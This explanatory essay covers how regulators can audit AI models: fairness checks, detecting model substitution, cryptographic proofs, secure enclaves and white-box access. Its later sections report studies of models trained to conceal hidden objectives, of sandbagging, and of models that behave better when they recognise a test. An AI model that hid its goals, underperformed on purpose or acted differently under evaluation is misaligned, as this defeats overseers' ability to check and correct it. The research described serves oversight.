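An auditor that has to send its queries openly can still keep the answers it expects secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor that has collected its own examples with correct answers. The auditor sends the examples to the provider and checks whether the replies treat the groups equally and whether they are about as accurate as a competent model's would be. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation.

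Checking replies against the auditor's correct answers works only if the provider does not know those answers. Otherwise, the provider can look for a set of replies that is both fair and plausible, and send that. Such a set must exist, because if no plausible model were fair, the auditor could have concluded that the provider was unfair without sending any queries. A public benchmark therefore does not protect against this kind of cheating.

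A private dataset gives only partial protection. The auditor has to allow for some errors to avoid accusing honest providers, and a dishonest provider can hide its changes within that allowance. A smaller allowance makes detection more likely. Detection also depends on the auditor's own labels. If they show no gap between the groups, the chance of catching a provider that makes the smallest possible changes is zero, because moving its answers towards equality does not move them further from the labels.

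Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on US census data, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as a smile. To fake fairness, they applied four existing methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit from 100 queries to 5,000 reduced the gap the provider could hide to nearly zero in only one of four settings, predicting smiles. Smiles are easy to predict, so the models' accuracy varies little and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors.

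Hiring is probably closer to the other three. Competent recruiters disagree about which applicants to advance, so an auditor would have to tolerate many apparent errors. Check queries from the public product avoid this problem because the auditor compares the model with itself, but the auditor needs a way to use the product unnoticed.

### Testing through ordinary accounts

An auditor can test covertly by sending queries that look like a customer's. The provider then cannot single them out and has to answer them as it answers everyone else's. Companies already test each other this way. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) relays a WIRED finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

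A hiring model is harder to test this way because its provider sells it to employers. The regulator would have to pose as an employer, find a real one willing to help, or send fictitious applications to real vacancies. A new account that submits 2,000 pairs of nearly identical résumés in an afternoon is easy to identify as an auditor's, so the regulator would also need to vary the wording and spread the queries over many accounts and several weeks. Rate limits on ordinary accounts would slow the test further.

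An auditor may do better to combine a small covert test with a large declared one. The declared test supplies most of the data, and the auditor can use the covert test to check whether the model answers differently when the provider knows the queries are the auditor's. Once the regulator publishes the covert queries or uses them in a case, the provider can prepare for them, so the next audit needs new ones.

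Even if the auditor's queries are perfectly concealed from the provider, the model itself may detect that it is being tested. An auditor who can read the model's internal signals has a better chance of noticing this. The provider may also have manipulated the model before the audit began. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes "hard" from "soft" manipulation. In hard manipulation, the provider edits the model's parameters by hand. Queries cannot reveal this, but the training data and code together can. In soft manipulation, the provider trains many models and presents the one that suits it best. All the answers are then genuine, so check queries find nothing wrong, and even an auditor who retrains the model from the same data and code will get the same result. The auditor would need records of the rejected models to discover the selection.

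### What the law has to permit

Each of these defences needs a different legal power. To run a hidden audit, the regulator must be able to make the provider answer many more queries than the regulator will read, commit to the answers, and run the retrieval protocol. A right only to use an API or see documents may not cover this. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) comes closer to providing these powers. A decision that demands access must specify the technical means, tools and conditions, and it can set minimum performance, including how many queries the provider must handle in a given time. The regulation does not mention private information retrieval, so a provider could argue that running such a protocol goes beyond giving access.

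Check queries need a penalty for false answers. If the chance of detection is 10%, a provider that cares only about money will cheat unless the penalty is roughly ten times what it stands to gain. The law must also let the regulator collect the known answers without telling the provider.

In an audit with prior knowledge, the regulator must keep its dataset secret at least until the provider has answered. Under the same European Commission regulation, a provider facing a fine cannot see the case file before it receives the preliminary findings. The Commission must then hand over the documents that the findings mention, except for confidential material. If the findings rely on the dataset, the provider may see much of it, so the regulator would be wise to collect a new one for its next audit. The Commission can also order the provider to disable logging of the Commission's queries, but software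 could still recognise a query as it arrives.

Covert testing has the clearest legal basis in the EU. The EU's market surveillance regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) requires member states to let their authorities acquire product samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them. The EU AI Act's *Article 74* extends this power to AI systems and allows authorities to use it remotely. *Article 75a* gives the Commission's AI Office the same power over the systems it supervises. The office can use it before opening an investigation, at which point it has to notify the company. Consumer protection authorities have a similar power to make test purchases, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

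An authority has good grounds to treat an account and several thousand queries as a "sample", because the AI Act expressly treats AI systems as products for this purpose and remote sampling would make little sense if the authority could not use the system online. A provider might still dispute this, since the word fits a physical product better than a hosted model. Researchers and campaign groups that open accounts under false names cannot rely on these powers.

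## Whether the audited model is the one the public uses

Even if every answer in an audit is genuine, the result applies to a product only if the product runs the same model in the same way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that save providers money: serving a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely (quantization), skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting the time the model spends reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. When a provider makes these changes only occasionally, customers cannot detect them from the text they receive.

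In the hiring example, the provider could respond to the regulator's six-point gap by saying that employers use a newer version, or that the hiring product instructs the model to ignore names. Unless the regulator can show that it tested the same system employers use, it has only measured an endpoint (an address that accepts queries) and cannot say much about employers' decisions.

### Comparing the API with a copy of the model

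An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check whether the API's answers look like the copy's. Checking for identical text would not work, because most models choose their words partly at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare the answers despite this randomness.

1. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt to the API once and runs it 100 times on its own copy.
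2. It scores all 101 answers by how surprising the copy finds their words. For each word, it looks up the position in the copy's list of likely next words, then averages the logarithms of those positions.
3. It calculates the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the API's. If 62 of the 100 do, the API's answer has a rank of 0.62. The auditor breaks ties at random.
4. It repeats this for 100 prompts and tests whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

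If the API runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A different model will tend to produce answers that the copy finds too surprising or too predictable, so the ranks bunch together. The auditor measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank:

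ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The sum compares each rank with the place it would have if all the ranks were evenly spaced. A large value is evidence that the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For three small open models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For two of the same models at 8 bits, the average was about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate the test allows, so the test did not detect the compression. It did much better with hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training (86% to 90%), and it also detected fine-tuning on only 500 examples.

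On live services, the test detected differences in the behavior of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, in 96% of trials at one hosting company and 99% at another. It detected differences in 9% of trials when only the type of chip changed. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which may be innocent. An older test that compares text character by character flagged one Mistral endpoint every time because the API left out a space at the start of each answer.

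### Comparing two endpoints by what they remember

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a copy of the model. It is meant for checking relay services, which resell access to other companies' models and can profit by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. The method uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which are obscure enough that other models often give a different answer but familiar enough that the model keeps giving the same one. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the auditor is checking whether it matches the genuine model's answer. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's recorded answer was 126°C.

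To build the test, the auditor asks the genuine model (the reference) to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields. The auditor asks about each fact again under different settings, keeps those with stable answers, and usually drops any that a small model also reproduces. The auditor then asks the reference all the remaining questions once more to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers to 4.3% of 681 questions changed, with a 99% upper confidence limit of about 6.4%. The auditor flags a suspect endpoint if its answers differ from the recorded ones at a rate significantly above that limit.

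Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarm when Fang and colleagues tested each of the 16 against itself. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached a 95% detection rate only when the provider diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a comparable one.

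Building the test's question sets for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. A single audit then cost at most $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Fang and colleagues also audited 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them sold as Claude models. One endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers from the real model on 47.9% of the questions. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and a flag shows only that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference's. But the pricing suggests that some relays were cutting costs. Among seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, the method flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

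### What a regulator would need for a closed model

Both tests assume a trustworthy reference. When the provider itself is under suspicion, its official API is part of what the regulator is checking.

For the rank-based test, the regulator would need the weights, or a copy of the model on a system it trusts, along with word probabilities and the settings the public product uses, which is close to white-box access. The knowledge-based test requires less access. The regulator can take its reference answers from the endpoint it audited and send the same questions to the public product through accounts the provider cannot identify. The provider would have to keep the audited version available and unchanged in the meantime. The regulator would also need to refresh the questions periodically. When Fang and colleagues retested GLM-5 after about six months, its disagreement with its own earlier answers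 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

The reference answers should come from the audit endpoint, because a provider trying to impress a regulator would put its better model there. When the served model was more expensive than the reference, the method missed 13 of 85 substitutions, because a stronger model can answer much of what a weaker one can.

Passing the test would not prove that the public uses the audited model. The method flagged none of nine endpoints that served compressed versions of a model. A provider could probably also retrain a model to treat women's résumés differently without much change in its answers about boiling points. A fairness audit would therefore benefit from a small covert test with résumé pairs.

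### The software between the model and the user

The same model can behave differently in two products because each product surrounds it with other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions from nine benchmarks to each chatbot's website and to the closest matching API. They asked every question five times on both, submitted the website and API queries within seconds of each other, and opened a fresh chat each time with personalisation turned off.

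All seven systems scored lower as chatbots than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The chatbots were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. The order of the systems changed too, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the API and chatbot rankings, where 1 would mean the same order.

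Some individual gaps between API and chatbot scores were large enough to reverse an audit's conclusion. One benchmark describes a personal dispute from each side and checks whether the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6% of cases through the API but only 44.2% as a chatbot. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower as a chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%).

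Several layers of software could be responsible, and Wang and colleagues could examine only some of them.

| Layer | What it does | What the experiment could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Picks the model or version that answers, for example by subscription or as part of a trial | Switching accounts made no significant difference; hidden trials remain possible |
| System instructions | Adds hidden text before the user's message | Adding published versions of this text to API queries made answers less consistent, as in the chatbots, but did not close the accuracy gap |
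| Retrieval and tools | Brings in web pages, files or remembered conversations | Turned off where possible, so the experiment did not measure their effect |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Control randomness and how long the model reasons | Changing them had a significant effect on accuracy in only one of the tests, and a small one |
| Post-processing | Formats, filters or replaces the answer | The scoring ignored formatting; filters on the provider's servers were out of sight |

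Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each chatbot used the same version of the model as the matching API, so part of the gap may also come from different weights. A regulator could settle this with the provider's routing records and its actual system instructions, or with an audit endpoint that sends queries through every layer of the product.

### Committing to a set of weights

A provider can make later substitution harder to hide by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. This short fingerprint, similar to the digest of answers in Godinot and colleagues' protocol, exposes any later change to the weights and, with a suitable scheme, does not reveal them.

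The commitment specifies which model was audited, but it doesn't show that the company's servers run that model. The auditor would still have to trust the provider on that. The commitment only has to be calculated once for each version, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Song's version of the commitment also covers the number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, so a provider could not quietly change those either.

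In the protocol that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) analyses, the provider commits to a model, the auditor then draws the test data, and the provider proves its result last. This order matters because a provider that saw the data first could commit to a model trained to pass on exactly those cases.

### Proving that an output came from the committed model

The provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that running the committed model on a given prompt produces the answer the API returned.

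Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. The auditor can pick a random vector r and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes much less computation than multiplying A by B, because it only multiplies matrices by vectors, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proof systems apply related random checks to every step of the model's calculation, using commitments in place of the matrices.

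These proofs have quickly become cheaper. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Proving a request of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving all 4,000 answers in the hiring audit would cost about $256 and take one GPU a little over four days.

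Proving every answer the public receives would be much more expensive, since each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer. A regulator could instead require the provider to log a commitment to each answer, then demand proofs for a random sample. If the provider had used another model for 1% of answers, 300 proofs would have about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At Solberg's price, those proofs would cost about $19.

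Solberg's system is unsuitable for public checks of a closed model because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick at roughly 111 tokens per second on one GPU. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token of the reply, and the system does not check random sampling. According to Song, FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to process the same input.

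Both systems also prove calculations done in whole numbers, whereas providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently between machines. Solberg's whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. A proof is therefore weak evidence about the public product unless the product also runs the whole-number version.

Song tries to avoid this problem by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider can fake just under half of the computation without being detected. This matters less when a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, because it then gets nearly every step wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much compute. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so it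 remains to be shown how much compute full proofs for the largest models would need. Other sampling methods need less compute or have been run on larger models. Verification takes 12 milliseconds in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), but the guarantee is weaker and each proof discloses some weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

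A provider can prove an audit score in much the same way. *zkLLMPoT* proves that committed weights achieve a stated result on public test text. With 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took under half a second. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) does this for calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Its proof shows the auditor whether the gap between confidence and accuracy on a reference dataset exceeds a public limit. The score is still subject to sampling error, and it is only as informative as the dataset.

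With all these proofs, the auditor has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof, and has to read the proven statement carefully. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an audit of a bank's credit-risk model in which the verdict is "compliant" if the declared model produced the scores, even if that model discriminates against women. Proofs may also leave out parts of the product. Song's proof, for example, covers a separate safety filter only if the provider commits to that filter too.

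### Running the audit in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these attestations to let people check that the answers they receive come from the audited model.

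The provider uploads its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent, so the provider cannot prepare answers for the auditor's queries. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The public product runs in another enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the published record at startup and runs the model only if the two match. Each user then receives a signed statement that links the reply to the audited model and its score.

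Anyone relying on this has to trust the chip's maker, its signing keys and its defences against physical and software attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. They expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Song notes that such protocols work only on particular GPUs, not on the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon make.

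For models too large for one GPU, Schnabl and colleagues propose auditing a compressed version and letting the provider serve the full one. An attestation can show that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the team's tests, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, though part of that difference came from other settings. An auditor would still need to test whether the audit's findings hold for the full model.

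## What access to a model's internals adds

Even when an auditor can show that it tested the right model, the outputs seldom reveal why the model behaved as it did. In the hiring example, the regulator may want to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex, or whether an untested wording would widen the gap. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that to answer such questions rigorously, auditors need the model's weights, activations and gradients, along with documents about how the company built it. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument, with mixed results.

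### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had been limited to black-box access and a few documents. Some companies wanted to keep those limits. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be "better methods", such as testing inputs and outputs, for checking a system's performance than access to its source code.

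White-box access makes it easier to find inputs on which a model fails. With gradients, an auditor can estimate which change of wording in a résumé would raise the model's "reject" score most, try the best candidates, and repeat from the new version. Without gradients, the auditor has to guess or send many more queries. A gradient search also finds strings of apparent gibberish that people would be very unlikely to try. An auditor with only an API can sometimes run the search on an open model and use the results against the proprietary one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

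An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, instead of searching for an input that would change them in the same way. If the model still behaves well, this is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search for bad prompts. If it misbehaves, the auditor has to check whether any real input could have the same effect.

Interpretation, the study of what a model's activations represent, could support claims that a model does not behave in a certain way when its outputs alone cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This argument is less useful in hiring, because a capable model will almost certainly represent the sex that a first name suggests, but may not use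 it in the decision. The auditor would have to suppress that signal and see whether the decisions change.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo most of a language model's safeguards. An auditor who fine-tunes a model therefore gets a better lower bound on what the model could do if someone stole the weights or if the provider sold fine-tuning as a service.

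Documents can help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training were unrepresentative, the auditor can test for the biases they were likely to have. But documents are a poor substitute for the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings.

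### Finding behaviour that a model conceals

An auditing game in 2025 gives limited support to the case for deeper access. In such games, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask teams to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the weights and training data, and report that the team limited to an API failed. That team also lacked the training data, so the game cannot show whether the weights or the data made the difference. One team's failure is also weak evidence about API access in general.

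Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

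With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool | What the audited model does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues raw text outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |

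One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then knew what to test, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.

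White-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training in concealment, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points, because the agent using them often followed false leads. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Part of the problem may be the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often struggled to turn the tools' results into the right guess. Researchers also planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, so flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

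The result weakens the claim that auditors need white-box access to find hidden behaviour, but it does not show that an ordinary API is enough. The three best tools all require control over the exact format of the model's input, which a provider may not offer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that prefilling beat white-box tools when the auditor asked directly about a model's secret. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret internally, so white-box tools have nothing to find in its activations.

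Fine-tuning has held up better. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect models that hid their abilities during tests. With prompts, transcripts and activations, the auditors classified one of five models correctly; when they could also fine-tune, they got two right. That is still poor, but training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, which is why the auditors could not use it to tell the two apart. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for showing that it was hiding something. (Taylor and colleagues warn that models which hide their abilities for other reasons may be harder to restore.)

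### Trading access for queries and computing power

A company that refuses to open its model may still allow more queries. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far queries and computing power can replace access. Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to do one audit task. They varied what the probe received from the audited model, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

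The score for two of the three tasks is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between two groups | Cuts the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Cuts it by 4 to 10 points with medium or large probes | Cuts it by 2 to 10 points |
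| Detecting manipulated answers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Help up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less | Add about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and let the probe use between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Access to the classifiers' internals made little difference because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The benefit of a larger probe may be partly an artefact of the experiment, because the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap, which an ordinary auditor can calculate with almost no computing power.

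In the manipulation task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. When the probe received only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however many queries it had, because a "yes" looks the same whether it belongs to this résumé or another. Internal signals helped because they carry traces of the input, and the hidden layer nearest the input added information that the middle layer did not. A black-box auditor can still catch manipulation if it already knows some of the true answers, as with the check queries in Godinot and colleagues' protocol. The experiment assumed that the developer passed on real activations, though from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think that faking several layers consistently would be harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

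The lie-detection task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from a benchmark in which the model was sometimes instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Here, extra data could almost make up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90, close to the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added much more for Mistral. A law that based its required level of access on tests of Gemma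 could easily set it too low for other models.

All these probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most training data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. For one kind, the scores on Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made these results slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor testing a new model for deception will not know which kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would do.

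A probe with a good AUROC can still produce many false positives. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 1% of replies are lies, only about 15% of the flagged replies will be lies.

The study covers three tasks. Two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark transcripts. Training the probes required examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to weights, training data or fine-tuning, so their results do not test much of Casper and colleagues' case. The results do suggest that a regulator measuring a hiring gap should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

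### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that detects a test may behave differently, which can make an audit misleading even if the provider is honest. For example, a hiring model might show less bias when scoring artificial-looking résumés that it identifies as a bias test than when scoring real ones.

The problem has already affected published tests. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results from scenarios designed to tempt models into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in a newer model,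 Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized".

An auditor can find verbalized awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, but needs other tools when the model does not write its awareness down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that this makes white-box access necessary. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic used internal measurements and found unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the written reasoning showed awareness at only 0.8%.

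Experiments on one OpenAI model suggest that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's reasoning during tests of whether it would act covertly. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who saw only the unedited results could have underestimated the model's rate of covert actions by almost half.

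With access to activations, an auditor can try to reduce the awareness itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this in six open models. The researcher collects activations while the model reads ordinary conversations and again while it reads test questions. The difference between the two sets gives a direction, c, that separates tests from ordinary use. The researcher can then "steer" the model by changing an activation a to

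a′ = a + αc

where α sets the strength. A negative α makes the model's internal state more like its state in ordinary use, and the auditor can check whether its behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misconduct increased, according to Apollo Research.

Steering may also damage the model in other ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering made Llama 3.1 8B worse at telling tests from real use and slightly less accurate on general tasks. Random changes of the same size did not have the same effects, which suggests that the direction of steering mattered. But the measured rates of awareness depend on the tool used, because nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test. A probe trained on one style of test may miss awareness in another, much as the lie detectors missed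 unfamiliar lies.

Auditors can also make tests more realistic, which requires less access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated coding work that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulation and compared it with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also ran tasks from those records through the simulation to see whether the task or the simulated setting made models suspect a test. A regulator could use employers' records to build and check a similar simulation of hiring. But a check that relied on the models' own statements would miss a model that recognised the simulation and concealed this.

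Apollo therefore has a good case for access to activations, although it would benefit from getting it. It asks companies to give outside evaluators raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations and a way to steer the model. It also wants outside evaluators to get whatever access a company's internal testers had, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Companies could meet all of these requests without handing over a copy of the weights.

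### Offering internal tools through an API

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them the weights. The same approach could work for most of the tools above:

| Tool | What the auditor sends | What the API returns |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A prompt | The probabilities of possible next tokens |
| Probe | Labelled examples and new prompts | A score for each new prompt |
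| Steering | Prompts, a direction and a strength | The altered model's replies |
| Gradient search | A description of the failure to look for | Inputs that cause it |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | Query access to the retrained model |

Casper and colleagues describe giving auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data, which they use to write tests that are then submitted to run on the real model and data. This lets auditors develop new methods without waiting for the provider to add them to the tests it offers. If a test needs more freedom than an API can give, the auditor can work at the company's premises on computers that prevent the weights from being copied off them.

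Deciding which results may leave the server is difficult. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small part of the weights would probably do little harm, but sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for settling a provider's objections to particular requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, lists seven security risks of outside evaluation, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the audit has ended.

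A provider that runs the analysis behind its own API could return false activations or probe scores. The auditor's findings therefore depend on the provider being honest, unless the auditor can check the calculation with cryptographic proofs or run it in a secure enclave.

### What logits reveal about the model

Token probabilities are among the easiest internal signals to provide, and they can save an auditor many queries. If a model rejects a résumé 91% of the time, an auditor without probabilities would have to repeat the query about 3,100 times to measure that rate to within one percentage point. An auditor with probabilities can get the rate from one query, provided the model answers in a single token. If the model reasons first, the probability applies only to an answer that follows that particular reasoning, so the auditor still has to repeat the query.

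Someone who can see a model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, can work out part of its design. To produce the logits, a language model calculates a list of h numbers called the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h is only a few thousand, so at most a few thousand lists can be independent and any others are mixtures of those. If someone collects more than h lists, counting the independent ones gives h, which is the width of the model and a clue to its total size. A further calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

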